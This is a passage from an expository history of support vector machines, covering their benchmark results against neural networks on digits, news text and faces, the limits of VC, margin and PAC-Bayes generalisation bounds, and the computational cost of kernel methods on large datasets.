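Guyon, Boser and Vapnik's 1992 paper *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers* reported results on digits from real mail, using 7,300 for training and 2,000 for testing. Polynomial kernels of degrees 2 to 5 had error rates of 5.8%, 5.2%, 4.9% and 5.2%. Their laboratory's convolutional network, later called LeNet 1, had an error rate of 5.1% on the same data. The best kernel made four fewer errors than the network, but chance alone moves a count of about 100 errors by ten or so either way. The result was still striking because the network's designers had spent years fitting its structure to images, while the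 kernel only multiplied pixel values together.

Cortes and Vapnik repeated the test three years later with the soft margin. Every kernel from degree 2 to degree 7 had an error rate between 4.2% and 4.7%. For comparison, they reported that two standard decision-tree programs misread 16% and 17% of the same digits, a fully connected network with one hidden layer misread 6.6% even with the best number of hidden units, and people misread 2.5%. The best SVM made 48 fewer mistakes than the fully connected network, which is too many to be due to chance. It made 18 fewer than LeNet 1, which might be chance. Cortes and Vapnik had also centred, straightened and smoothed the images first, which helped the SVM.

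### MNIST

Cortes and Vapnik tried the larger MNIST set in a benchmark study at Bell Laboratories. The study lasted two weeks, so they had time to train only one kind of SVM. They chose a polynomial kernel of degree 4 because it had worked on the postal digits, and they did not preprocess the images. The SVM misread 1.1% of the 10,000 test digits.

In the same comparison, by LeCun and colleagues, the error rate was 1.7% for LeNet 1, 1.6% for the fully connected network and 1.1% for LeNet 4, a larger convolutional network. They put the uncertainty of these figures at about 0.1 percentage points. LeNet 5 reached 0.9% and the boosted committee of three LeNet 4s reached 0.7%, but both trained on extra images made by shifting, rotating and skewing the originals. LeNet 4 and the SVM also tied on a measure that matters more to a bank, the share of digits a machine must pass to a person to bring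 the error rate on the rest down to 0.5%. That share was 1.8% for each of them and 0.5% for the boosted committee.

The SVM was much slower to use than LeNet 4. It stored about 25,000 training images and took two seconds to classify a digit on a Sun workstation, while LeNet 4 took 0.03 seconds. It also needed 11 megabytes of memory, while LeNet 4 needed less than 0.1 megabytes. Convexity had not yet made training fast, since the SVM took ten days to train and LeNet 4 took fourteen.

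LeCun and colleagues called the SVM's accuracy "most remarkable" because the method used no built-in knowledge of the geometry of images. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the SVM would do just as well, because a polynomial kernel depends on the images only through $x \cdot z$, and reordering the terms of this sum doesn't change it. A fully connected network would also do just as well, but a convolutional network would lose most of its advantage because it detects small patterns in neighbouring pixels.

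The fairest comparison for the SVM is therefore with the fully connected network. The SVM's lead was larger than the network's 1.6% error rate suggests, because that figure was for straightened images. On unstraightened images, like those the SVM received, the network misread 4.7%. But much of that gap was due to the computers of the time. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, got 1.6% from a fully connected network with 800 hidden units, trained on the original images alone. They suggested that the improvement came from hardware that had become about thirty times faster, which allowed hundreds of passes through the data, and from a different loss function, which sped up training.

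### Teaching an SVM about images

Shifting a digit one pixel to the left changes many of its 784 pixel values but not which digit it is. An SVM can learn this only from examples. The obvious remedy is to add shifted copies of the training images, but four copies of each would add 240,000 examples, and SVM training was already slow.

In 1996 Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, used the fact that only the support vectors determine the boundary. Their virtual support vector method has three steps:

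1. Train an SVM in the usual way and keep only its support vectors.
2. Shift each of these by one pixel up, down, left and right. The shifted copies are the "virtual" support vectors.
3. Train a second SVM on the copies.

The first classifier for the digit 9 had 2,720 support vectors, so the second needed only 10,880 examples. The whole procedure took about twice as long as ordinary training. It lowered the error rate of the ten classifiers combined from 1.4% to 1.0%.

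The second machine had more than twice as many support vectors as the first, which made it even slower to use. Burges and Schölkopf therefore replaced them with a much smaller set of artificial vectors, chosen to change the boundary as little as possible. They replaced 6,348 vectors with 127 for the digit 9. The resulting machine was 22 times faster than the original SVM and had an error rate of 1.1%. Finding the artificial vectors meant adjusting around 50,000 numbers by a downhill search that was not guaranteed to reach the best values, and they stopped it when progress became too slow. To compete on speed, they had given up part of the certainty that made the SVM attractive. LeNet 5 and the boosted committee were still both faster and more accurate, and Burges and Schölkopf conceded, "Clearly SVMs are not in this league yet."

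Later accounts disagree on the SVM's results. Simard and colleagues list an SVM at 1.4% error and a virtual SVM at 0.6%, and mark both as trained on distorted images, citing a 2002 paper by DeCoste and Schölkopf. The first mark looks like a mistake, because Burges and Schölkopf had reported 1.4% for their ordinary SVM, with a kernel of degree 5, before they shifted any images. The virtual SVM's figures differ because they come from successive versions, with 1.0% in the 1996 experiments, 0.8% soon afterwards with another kernel, and 0.6% by 2002. Cortes and Vapnik's ordinary SVM and the fast version of the virtual SVM both had an error rate of 1.1%.

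With the figures sorted in this way, one can compare methods that had the same kind of training images.

| Method | Original images only | With shifted or similarly altered copies | With elastic copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1.1% to 1.4% | 0.6% to 1.0% (virtual SVM) | not in these studies |
| Fully connected network, 800 hidden units | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LeNet 5 | 0.95% | 0.8% | not in these studies |
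| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network | not in these studies | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Simard and colleagues invented the elastic copies. To make one, a program moves every pixel by a random amount and smooths the movements so that neighbouring pixels move together, which imitates the small tremors of a writer's hand. The convolutional network that reached 0.4% was simple, with two convolutional layers followed by 100 hidden units. John Platt, the inventor of SMO, was one of its three designers.

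On the original images, the SVM was somewhat better than the fully connected network and somewhat worse than LeNet 5. Adding altered copies made more difference than the choice between an SVM and a network, cutting the SVM's error from 1.4% to 0.6% and the fully connected network's from 1.6% to 0.7%. The record of 0.4% doesn't quite show that the SVM was worse, because none of these studies trained an SVM on elastic copies. Digits were also an easy case, and convolutional networks later gained a clearer lead on photographs of objects, in the NORB and ImageNet tests.

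### Sorting the news

Text suited the SVM better than images did. Joachims's 1998 paper *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* tested it on Reuters news stories that people had sorted into categories such as company earnings, grain and shipping. The paper used 9,603 stories for training and 3,299 for testing. Each story became a list of 9,962 numbers, one for every word that occurred often enough, almost all of them zero because a story uses few of the words. A separate classifier for each of 90 categories decided whether a story belonged to that category.

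Error rate is not very informative here, since a classifier that always answers no is nearly always right about a rare category, so Joachims used precision and recall. Precision is the share of the stories put in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's stories that the classifier finds. Raising the score a story needs to be put in a category usually increases precision and reduces recall, and the value at which they are equal is called the breakeven point. Over all categories, it was 86.4% for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. Naive Bayes, the "simple Bayes" model that did well on the hospital data, reached 72.0%, and Rocchio's method, which compares a story with the average story in the category, reached 79.9%.

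Joachims also used 20,000 medical abstracts, half for training and half for testing, with 23 categories of disease and 15,561 words.

| Method | Breakeven point on medical abstracts |
|---|---|
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 50.0% |
| Rocchio | 56.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.1% |
| SVM, polynomial kernel | 65.9% |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 66.0% |

The Gaussian SVM beat nearest neighbours, its closest rival, in all 23 categories.

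If anything, the comparison favoured the older methods, because Joachims ran them with several settings and reported whichever did best on the test set. For the SVM, he picked the kernel setting with the lowest estimated VC dimension, which he calculated from the margin without using the test data. The theory was therefore useful in practice, though the choice made little difference among the four Gaussian settings he tried on Reuters, which all scored between 86.2% and 86.5%.

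Joachims gave several reasons why text should suit an SVM. Text has thousands of different words, but a wide margin can limit the classifier's capacity however many there are. He also argued that few words are irrelevant. He ranked the Reuters words by how much information they give about one category, then trained naive Bayes on only those ranked 4,001st and below. It still did much better than chance, so a classifier that discards most words may lose information. Finally, flat boundaries could separate the training examples in all the medical categories and many of the Reuters ones.

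The last reason, separability, is weaker than it seems. With 15,561 words as features and only 10,000 training abstracts, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling, including a random one, so we learn little about medicine from separability. The SVM needed a wide margin, or at least a wider one than random labels would allow.

The argument against discarding words did not hold up well either. In *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (1998), Dumais, Platt and colleagues gave a linear SVM only the 300 most informative words for each category, and recorded only whether each word was present. Its breakeven point was 87.0% on the same division of the Reuters stories, with 118 categories, compared with 84.2% for Joachims's linear SVM, which used all the words. The two studies differ in other details, but 300 words per category were evidently enough.

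Dumais and colleagues' SVM averaged 92.0% on the ten largest categories, ahead of decision trees at 88.4%, Bayesian networks at 85.0% and naive Bayes at 81.5%. Decision trees were slightly better on wheat and corn, perhaps because a few words are enough to tell whether a story is about either. Thanks to Platt's SMO, the SVM took less than two seconds to learn one of the large categories, while decision trees took about 70 and Bayesian networks about 145. Classifying a story required adding at most 300 numbers. Such results attracted new followers to the method. The editor who introduced *Support vector machines*, a 1998 collection of essays, called it an "interesting new racehorse in the Machine Learning stable" and had first heard about it in a talk by Susan Dumais.

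The two studies show that SVMs beat the usual methods for sorting documents. Neither study included a neural network, although other researchers had already tried networks on text, so the results don't show how a well-trained network would have done.

### Finding faces

An early test on photographs compared an SVM with a neural network. In 1997 Osuna, Freund and Girosi trained an SVM to detect faces, using their method of training on fixed-size subsets of the data. Their program slid a 19-by-19-pixel window over a photograph at several scales, and the SVM, which had a degree-2 polynomial kernel, decided whether each window contained a face.

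The rival was a system by Sung and Poggio, also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It measured how far each window was from several clusters of typical faces and of things that resemble faces, and passed these distances to a neural network. On 313 good photographs with one face each, the SVM found 97.1% of the faces with 4 false alarms, and the older system found 94.6% with 2. On 23 harder photographs with 155 faces in total, both found 74.2%, but the SVM raised 20 false alarms and the older system 11. The two systems were roughly equal in accuracy, but the SVM did not use the clusters that Sung and Poggio had designed for the task.

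### Why the SVMs did well

In both face detection and digit reading, the SVM caught up with a specialised system after much less work. LeCun and colleagues had developed LeNet 4 by running a series of experiments on its structure and studying its mistakes. Cortes and Vapnik matched it in two weeks with the one kernel they had time to try. This was a good reason for someone with a few thousand examples and no experience of training networks to choose an SVM, whatever they thought of the theorems.

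It is harder to say whether the guarantees were responsible for the low error rates, because some methods without them did just as well. On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour method by Simard and others also misread 1.1% of the digits. It has no training problem to solve, and its accuracy comes from a distance measure that ignores small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness. On Reuters, a committee of 100 decision trees trained by boosting reached 87.8%, slightly above Dumais and colleagues' SVM, though it was much more complicated to train.

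The comparisons also changed several things at once. An SVM differs from a neural network in its features, loss function and margin as well as in having a convex training problem, so a lower error rate cannot be attributed to any one of these. One of the oldest experiments comes closer to separating them. Boser and colleagues trained two linear classifiers on half of the laboratory's first 1,200 digits and tested them on the other half. The classifier trained to minimise squared error misread 12.7% of the test digits, and the one trained to maximise the margin misread 3.2%. Both training problems are convex, so both classifiers were certain to reach their best solution, and convexity cannot explain the difference. It came from the choice of what to optimise, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already chosen to maximise the margin in the 1960s.

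## How much were the guarantees worth in practice?

Burges advocated SVMs, but in his 1998 tutorial he cautioned that no theory guaranteed high accuracy for a given family of SVMs on a given problem. He called the usual explanations for their low error rates "plausibility arguments". The statistical guarantee was weaker than the optimisation guarantee, which nobody disputed because training did reach the lowest value of its objective.

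The VC bound gives no useful limit for these classifiers because their capacity is enormous. Burges proved that, if $C$ can take any value, an SVM's VC dimension is one more than the smallest number of dimensions its feature space can have. For images of 16 by 16 pixels and the kernel $(x \cdot z)^4$, the VC dimension is 183,181,377, while the postal training set had about 7,300 digits. For the Gaussian kernel it is infinite, because any number of points can be placed so far apart that the kernel is almost 0 for every pair. Each point's score then depends almost entirely on its own multiplier and on $b$, so the SVM can give the points any combination of labels.

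A classifier with infinite VC dimension can still predict well. A nearest-neighbour classifier often does, even though it stores all its training examples and so has zero training error and an infinite VC dimension.

The argument that the margin solves this problem does not hold for an SVM. It limits the VC dimension to $R^2/\gamma^2 + 1$, whatever the number of features, but only if $\gamma$ is fixed before anyone sees the data, and an SVM's user learns the margin only after training. Picking the family to suit the data is the same mistake as picking one of the thousand coin-tossing rules after seeing their scores. Burges described a related classifier for which the argument does work. Unlike an SVM, it gives no label to points that fall inside the margin or outside the ball containing the training data, and these points never count as mistakes.

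### A bound for a margin found in the data

Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, repaired the argument by letting the nested families depend on the data. MLweb's *Margin-based error bound uniform in the margin* explains that the aim is a bound that holds for all values of the margin at once. One way to get it is to list possible margins in advance and give each a share of the permitted failure probability $\eta$. The bounds for all the listed margins then hold together with probability at least $1-\eta$, so the user may look at the data and apply whichever one fits. This loosens each bound only slightly, because the share enters only through a logarithm. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues called the general idea "luckiness". Here, a user gets a good bound only if the data happen to have a wide margin.

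Let $\kappa = R^2/\gamma^2$. For a classifier that makes no training mistakes, their result is

$$R(w) \le \frac{2}{n}\Big(64\,\kappa \,\log_2\!\frac{en}{8\kappa}\,\log_2(32n) + \log_2\frac{2n}{\eta}\Big).$$

The bound does not depend on the number of features, so it applies even to the Gaussian kernel, but its constants are large. In *From Margin To Sparsity* (2000), Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson used a $\kappa$ of about 600, a value Vapnik had reported for handwritten digits. With the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, the formula then gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 136, or 13,600%. The limit drops below 100% only at about 33 million digits. Graepel and colleagues calculated that a limit of 11.2% would require more than 410 million.

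The 11.2% figure comes from another kind of bound, based on the number of support vectors, which already gave that figure for the digit 0 with the 60,000 examples available. Suppose $d$ support vectors out of $n$ examples determine the classifier. If its error rate exceeds $\varepsilon$, it labels the other $n-d$ examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-d}$. There are $\binom{n}{d}$ ways to choose the $d$ examples, so multiplying the two bounds the probability that any choice gives such a classifier. This is the Moscow argument of 1963, applied to subsets of the data instead of rules. For the digit 9, whose SVM had 2,765 support vectors, the bound limits the error rate to 19.6% with 95% probability, while the measured rate was 0.6%.

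Across the ten digits, these bounds ranged from 8.6% to 19.6%, while the measured errors ranged from 0.1% to 0.6%. Only about a tenth of the images show any particular digit, so a program that always answers "no" is wrong about 10% of the time, and only the bound for the digit 1 was lower than that.

Graepel and colleagues also applied the bound to Rosenblatt's perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, using the same kernel as the SVM. Its measured errors were nearly identical to the SVM's, from 0.2% to 0.7%, and its bounds were lower for every digit, from 6.0% to 14.6%, so maximising the margin gave no advantage in provable error. The old theorem about the perceptron explains why this can happen. If some boundary has a wide margin, the perceptron makes few mistakes before it separates the data, and each mistake adds at most one example to the list that determines the classifier, so the list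 stays short. No such theorem holds for the SVM. If the data lie on two parallel lines, for instance, every example can become a support vector, while the perceptron uses at most two.

Later proofs gave tighter bounds. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) reduced the constant in an earlier margin bound from 1,000 to 9 or 18 and removed a squared logarithm.

### Where the accuracy goes

Bottou, in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, lists five places where the standard proof loses accuracy:

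1. The bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution of examples, and real data are rarely that bad.
2. It covers every function in the family, including those that no sensible training procedure would choose.
3. The step that replaces the true error with the error on a second sample uses a cautious inequality.
4. The VC dimension gives only an upper limit on the number of labellings.
5. The proof adds up the failure probabilities of all the labellings, which exaggerates the total if many of them fail together.

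Bottou repeatedly split 1,000 MNIST digits at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing. A version of LeNet 5 with 60,000 weights typically misread 7.5% of the training digits and 14% of the test digits. A network of that size can presumably produce all $2^{1000}$ patterns of right and wrong answers on the 1,000 digits, in which case the bound only limits the test error to 125%.

Counting only the patterns that training produces should tighten the bound. No pattern occurred twice in 18,000 runs, which suggests that there are more than 100 million of them, but even a count of that size would bring the bound to within a factor of two of the measured gap. The patterns also resembled one another much more than expected by chance. If one has a misleading training error, many others will too, and the proof counts this single accident repeatedly. By treating similar patterns as one, Bottou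 obtained a limit within a factor of two of the observed 14%. This required thousands of training runs and the labels of all the test digits, so the method is more useful for explaining why the bound is loose than for predicting an error rate in practice.

Other researchers avoided assuming the worst-case distribution by measuring capacity on the training inputs themselves. Koltchinskii did this in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, as did Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. The method is to label each input by coin toss and measure how closely the best function in the family can match the labels, averaged over many such labellings. This average, called the Rademacher complexity, is near 1 for a family that can fit any labels and near 0 for one that can fit few. For a particular dataset, it can be much smaller than the VC dimension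 suggests.

### What a test set could guarantee

For anyone who only wanted to know a finished classifier's error rate, testing it on new examples was easier than calculating a VC bound. Cortes and Vapnik's SVM misread 1.1% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Because those digits were not used in training, elementary statistics gives 95% confidence that its true error rate was below about 1.3%. This statistical guarantee, like the VC bound, requires independent examples from a single distribution. It does not require a VC dimension, a margin or a convex problem, so it works equally well for a neural network. Bottou remarks that thousands of machine learning papers rely on this kind of evidence.

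Examples held out for testing cannot be used for training, which mattered when a laboratory had 7,000 digits. Cross-validation reduces this waste, and practitioners relied on it to choose $C$ and the kernel. They needed it especially for the kernel, because the theory assumed one had already been chosen. Burges complained that "the kernel is a very big rug under which to sweep parameters".

### Guarantees for neural networks

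Neural networks also had theorems about performance on new data. Peter Bartlett, who proved the 1998 margin bound with three others, had already proved a similar bound for neural networks. He presented it at NIPS in 1996, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...*, and published the full version in 1998 as *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*.

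The VC dimension of a network grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so VC theory suggested that a network needs at least that many examples. In practice, networks often did well with far fewer. Bartlett pointed out that VC theory looks only at whether an answer is right, whereas a network trained on squared error also learns to give scores far from zero. He therefore used a stricter measure of capacity. The fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$ is the size of the largest set of points on which the family can produce every labelling with at least $\gamma$ to spare at each point. Let $d$ be this dimension at scale $\gamma/16$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every function $f$ in the family has an error rate below

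$$\frac{\#\{i : |f(x_i)| < \gamma \text{ or the sign is wrong}\}}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\Big(d \ln\frac{50en}{d}\,\log_2(1250n) + \ln\frac{4}{\eta}\Big)}.$$

If a network has one hidden layer and the absolute values of the weights into its output unit add up to at most $A$, its fat-shattering dimension is at most about $A^2/\gamma^2$ times the number of inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, so adding more doesn't raise it as long as those weights still add up to at most $A$.

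This result is directly relevant to the digit reader that had puzzled LeCun and colleagues because it had more weights than training examples. Bartlett saw his theorem as a formal version of an intuition they shared, that a network with small weights behaves much like a linear classifier. The theorem also gave a reason for weight decay and early stopping, which network researchers already used and which keep weights small.

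The bound was no better than the SVM bound at predicting the error rate. With 60,000 examples and $\eta = 0.05$, the square root is already about 12% when $d = 1$, and it is 99% when $d = 100$. The dimension also rises steeply with depth. If $A = 10$, going from two layers of weights to three multiplies Bartlett's estimate by about a million. By 1998 both methods had margin-based theorems about new data, but the limits were too high to be useful, so the SVM's clear theoretical advantage was in optimisation.

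### Theory as a guide to design

Defenders of the theory replied that a bound can be useful even if nobody believes its value, because it may still show which of two classifiers is better. Burges had evidence for this. He trained Gaussian SVMs of different kernel widths on 10,000 digits, tested them on 60,000 others, and computed the VC bound for each width using the margin formula, although the formula does not strictly apply, for the reasons he had given. The bound was about a hundred times the measured error, but both were lowest at almost the same width. For the digits 2 to 9, the $\sigma^2$ that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best one. The test for the digit 1 was inconclusive.

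In the same experiment, the leave-one-out bound was closer to the true error, but it had no minimum in the range of widths Burges tried, so it did not help in choosing the width. Bartlett and Mendelson also saw error bounds as useful for choosing between models.

The defenders' best argument is the SVM. Vapnik and Chervonenkis looked for wide margins before there was much experimental evidence for them, and the choice worked well decades later on the first Bell Laboratories digits. Still, a factor of two in $\sigma^2$ is not very precise. Someone with a few held-out examples could find a better kernel width by trying several, as most users did.

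Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, argued against relying on guarantees in *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism*, a 2015 KDnuggets article. Most guarantees, he wrote, ensure a result close to the best in some family, but even the best may be poor. A human editor guarantees nothing but can improve a document far more than a spell-checker that reliably catches certain errors. Lipton added that comparing an algorithm with a weaker family can improve its guarantee without improving the algorithm. He also thought that theory may have saved machine learning when the rest of AI was promising too much, and that large test sets had since made it easier to do without theory.

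### Networks that fit random labels

By 2016, neural networks were outperforming kernel methods, often with many more weights than training examples. The statistician Leo Breiman had noticed the conflict with theory in 1995, but a simple experiment made it hard to ignore. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings.

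| Network and labels | Weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, true labels | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception, random labels | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512, true labels | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512, random labels | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% |

Inception, a convolutional network, memorised the random labels perfectly, and training took only a few times longer than with the true labels. A larger version learned 95% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks could even fit labels to images made of random noise.

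This result rules out explanations that depend only on the family of functions and the training procedure. Both were identical in the two runs, so any bound based only on them must give the same figure for true and random labels. On random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points. A valid bound must therefore allow a gap that large on the true labels too, where the actual gap was 14 points. Bounds based on VC dimension have this problem. So do bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels, because this family fit them perfectly.

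Even a relatively small network can fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that $2n + d$ weights are enough for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. Their proof projects the examples onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives the network one hidden unit per example. Each unit outputs zero until just before its example's position, then increases linearly. Moving along the line, one can set each output weight to fit the next example without changing the network's output on earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in their experiments, this comes to about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their networks.

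Zhang and colleagues turned off weight decay and all the similar restraints that would usually be credited with keeping a network from using its full capacity. The Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet it fell from 78% to 60%, a serious loss but still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

The random-label argument applies only partly to margin bounds, because they depend on the labels. A classifier that memorises random labels would usually have a narrower margin or larger weights than one trained on true labels, and so a worse bound. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin's point that the random-label result alone does not rule out such bounds.

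### The same puzzle in kernel machines

Zhang and colleagues found that kernel methods behave in much the same way. They fitted the MNIST labels exactly by solving one large system of linear equations, with no penalty on the weights, and got a test error of 1.2%. The kernel table took 30 gigabytes, which had been out of the question for Platt in 1998, and the solution took under three minutes. Adding a penalty did not help. When they first ran the images through a standard set of filters, the error halved to 0.6% although the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390. That is awkward for a theory in which shorter weight vectors mean fewer errors. (A margin bound would also take account of the radius of the data in each feature space, which they did not give.)

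Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, tested kernel machines on six real datasets and two artificial ones. Machines that fitted their training data exactly achieved the best or nearly the best test performance in every case, and stopping the training early helped little or not at all. The researchers then corrupted some of the labels. In one artificial dataset, the classes overlapped, so even the ideal classifier would be wrong 15.9% of the time. A kernel machine that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, stayed within five percentage points of the ideal error.

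Noise of this kind makes useful bounds almost impossible. If 80% of the MNIST labels are random, the best possible classifier gets 72% of the test labels wrong, and guessing gets 90% wrong. A machine that fits its training set exactly has no training error, so any informative bound on the gap between training and test error has to lie between 72% and 90%. Belkin and colleagues knew of no bound that precise. They also proved that, for a machine with a Gaussian kernel to fit all its noisy labels by a fixed margin, the length of its weight vector must grow almost exponentially with the number of examples. Most kernel bounds grow with that length, so they get worse with more data, while the measured error does not.

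A kernel's ability to fit random labels was also a poor guide to its performance. Belkin and colleagues compared the Gaussian kernel with the Laplacian kernel $e^{-\|x-z\|/\sigma}$, which has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is smooth. On MNIST, the Laplacian needed 4 passes through the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian needed 20 and 873. Yet the two kernels had very similar test errors.

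The 1998 margin bound is still true, and the classical theory can still apply to clean digits, which have almost no label noise. But where labels are noisy, there turned out to be no useful explanation for the success of kernel methods, just as there was none for networks.

### Double descent

Structural risk minimisation predicts that test error first falls and then rises as capacity grows. In 2019 Belkin and others extended the curve past the point where a model has just enough capacity to fit all its training data. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, the test error peaked near that point and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent, and other researchers later found decades-old examples of it.

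A linear model shows how this can happen. With as many weights as examples, usually only one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and it must fit the label errors too, however large the weights become. If there is a single training example, its label is too high by 1, and the model has one feature with a value of 0.01, the weight will be off by 100. If the model instead has a hundred features with values around 1, the shortest weight vector that fits the same error has a length of only about 0.1. Gradient descent on a linear model finds this shortest vector if it starts from zero, because every step adds a multiple of some training example. The extra weights can therefore make the fitted function less steep.

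Alicia Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that the number of weights is the wrong measure of capacity here. They counted the effective number of parameters for several of the methods in the 2019 study and recovered the traditional U-shaped curve, but they did not examine deep networks.

Another result from 2019 struck at uniform convergence itself. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a space of many dimensions. They then moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label accordingly. The network got almost all of these moved points wrong, though it did well on fresh random points. But a set of moved points is just as likely to occur as a training set. Even if one considers only functions that training really produces, then, a typical sample exists on which one of them does terribly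 despite a low true error. A bound on the largest gap has to allow for that, so it must be close to 100%. (The argument concerns the two-sided form of uniform convergence, since the error on the moved points is too high and not too low.)

### Bounds that favour some functions over others

A different line of theory does give limits below 100% for large networks. It goes back to the late 1990s, when David McAllester introduced what became known as PAC-Bayes bounds. The simplest version changes one step of the 1963 argument. Instead of giving each of $N$ functions an equal share of the permitted failure probability, one decides before seeing the data on a weight $P(f)$ for every function, with the weights adding up to 1, and divides the failure probability in proportion. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every function then satisfies

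$$R(f) \le R_{\text{emp}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\eta}}{2n}}.$$

With equal weights of $1/N$, the bound has the same $\ln N$ term as before. But *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that if training finds a function that had a large weight, the bound is as tight as if the family had been small. This holds even if the family as a whole can fit any labels.

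One can give more weight $P$ to functions with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of $B$ bits, then $\ln(1/P)$ is at most about $0.69B + 2\ln B$. The fully connected digit reader has 123,300 parameters stored at 32 bits each, or 3.9 million bits in total, so with 60,000 examples the square root in the bound is about 480%. If someone could compress the network to 10,000 bits without spoiling its accuracy, the square root would be 24%.

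Full PAC-Bayes bounds save more bits by using a random mixture of similar networks, because the weights then don't have to be specified exactly. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy adjusted such mixtures to make the bound as low as possible. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained upper bounds on test error of roughly 16% to 22% for networks whose actual test error was around 3%. These bounds were several times too high, but they were well below the 50% error of random guessing, even though the networks had far more weights than training examples.

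*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that similar methods now give informative bounds for language models with billions of parameters. These models train on so much text that $n$ is huge, which helps make the bounds informative. The bounds concern how well a model predicts text from the same source as its training data, so they don't guarantee that its answers are correct.

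Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On this view, double descent and the fitting of random labels are puzzling only if a model is judged by the size of the whole family of functions it can represent. A model can have a very large family and still mildly prefer the simple functions in it. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of $x$, which fits a sensible curve to simple data but can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, which is a kernel method, reproduces the main findings of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

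Zhang and Wilson both hold that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to explain why large networks predict well, though their titles suggest more disagreement. Wilson defends an older theory, PAC-Bayes, which played no part in the original case for the SVM.

Sterkenburg and colleagues see a gap in explanations that rely on simplicity. Classical theory links low error on new data to the capacity of a whole family of functions, so a small family of very complicated functions gets the same guarantee as an equally small family of simple ones. According to newer accounts, training tends to produce simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to low error on new data.

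The formula with $P(f)$ does not close this gap by itself, because it holds for any weights chosen in advance, including weights that favour elaborate functions. Giving more weight to short files leads to a low limit only if training also finds a network that fits the data and compresses well, which depends on the data and the training procedure.

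## How did large datasets change what made a good learning method?

By the mid-2000s, researchers had training sets of half a million examples or more. In principle, more examples help any classifier make fewer errors on new data. But the SVM's optimisation guarantee only ensures that training can reach the best solution, not that it gets there in an acceptable time. For kernel methods, the computation needed for training grew much faster than the number of examples.

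### The cost of comparing every pair

The full table of kernel values for $n$ examples has $n^2$ entries, so it grows from 29 gigabytes for the 60,000 digits of MNIST to about 11.5 terabytes for 1.2 million examples.

SVM solvers don't need the whole table of kernel values. As Bottou and Lin explain, a kernel value affects the solution only if at least one of its two examples is a support vector, since otherwise it is multiplied by zero. An efficient solver computes 15% to 50% more values than it needs, keeps the frequently used ones in memory and recalculates the rest. Training often takes less time than filling in the whole table would.

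These savings make training faster but hardly change how the time grows with $n$. Suppose a solution has $S$ support vectors, and $k$ of them have multipliers strictly between 0 and the limit $C$. Even if the multipliers at 0 and at $C$ were already known, finding the other $k$ would mean solving $k$ linear equations, which takes roughly $k^3$ operations. Just checking a finished solution takes about $nS$ operations, because each of the $n$ examples needs a score that is a sum over the $S$ support vectors.

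If $S$ grows in proportion to $n$, the check alone takes time proportional to $n^2$. When $C$ is large, few multipliers reach the limit, so $k$ is close to $S$ and solving the equations takes time proportional to $n^3$. Bottou and Lin report that good solvers come close to these rates in practice. Ten times as much data therefore requires 100 to 1,000 times as much work. Platt's program needed more than five hours to learn the digit 8 from 60,000 examples. At these rates, 600,000 examples would have taken the same computer between three weeks and seven months.

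### Noise and support vectors

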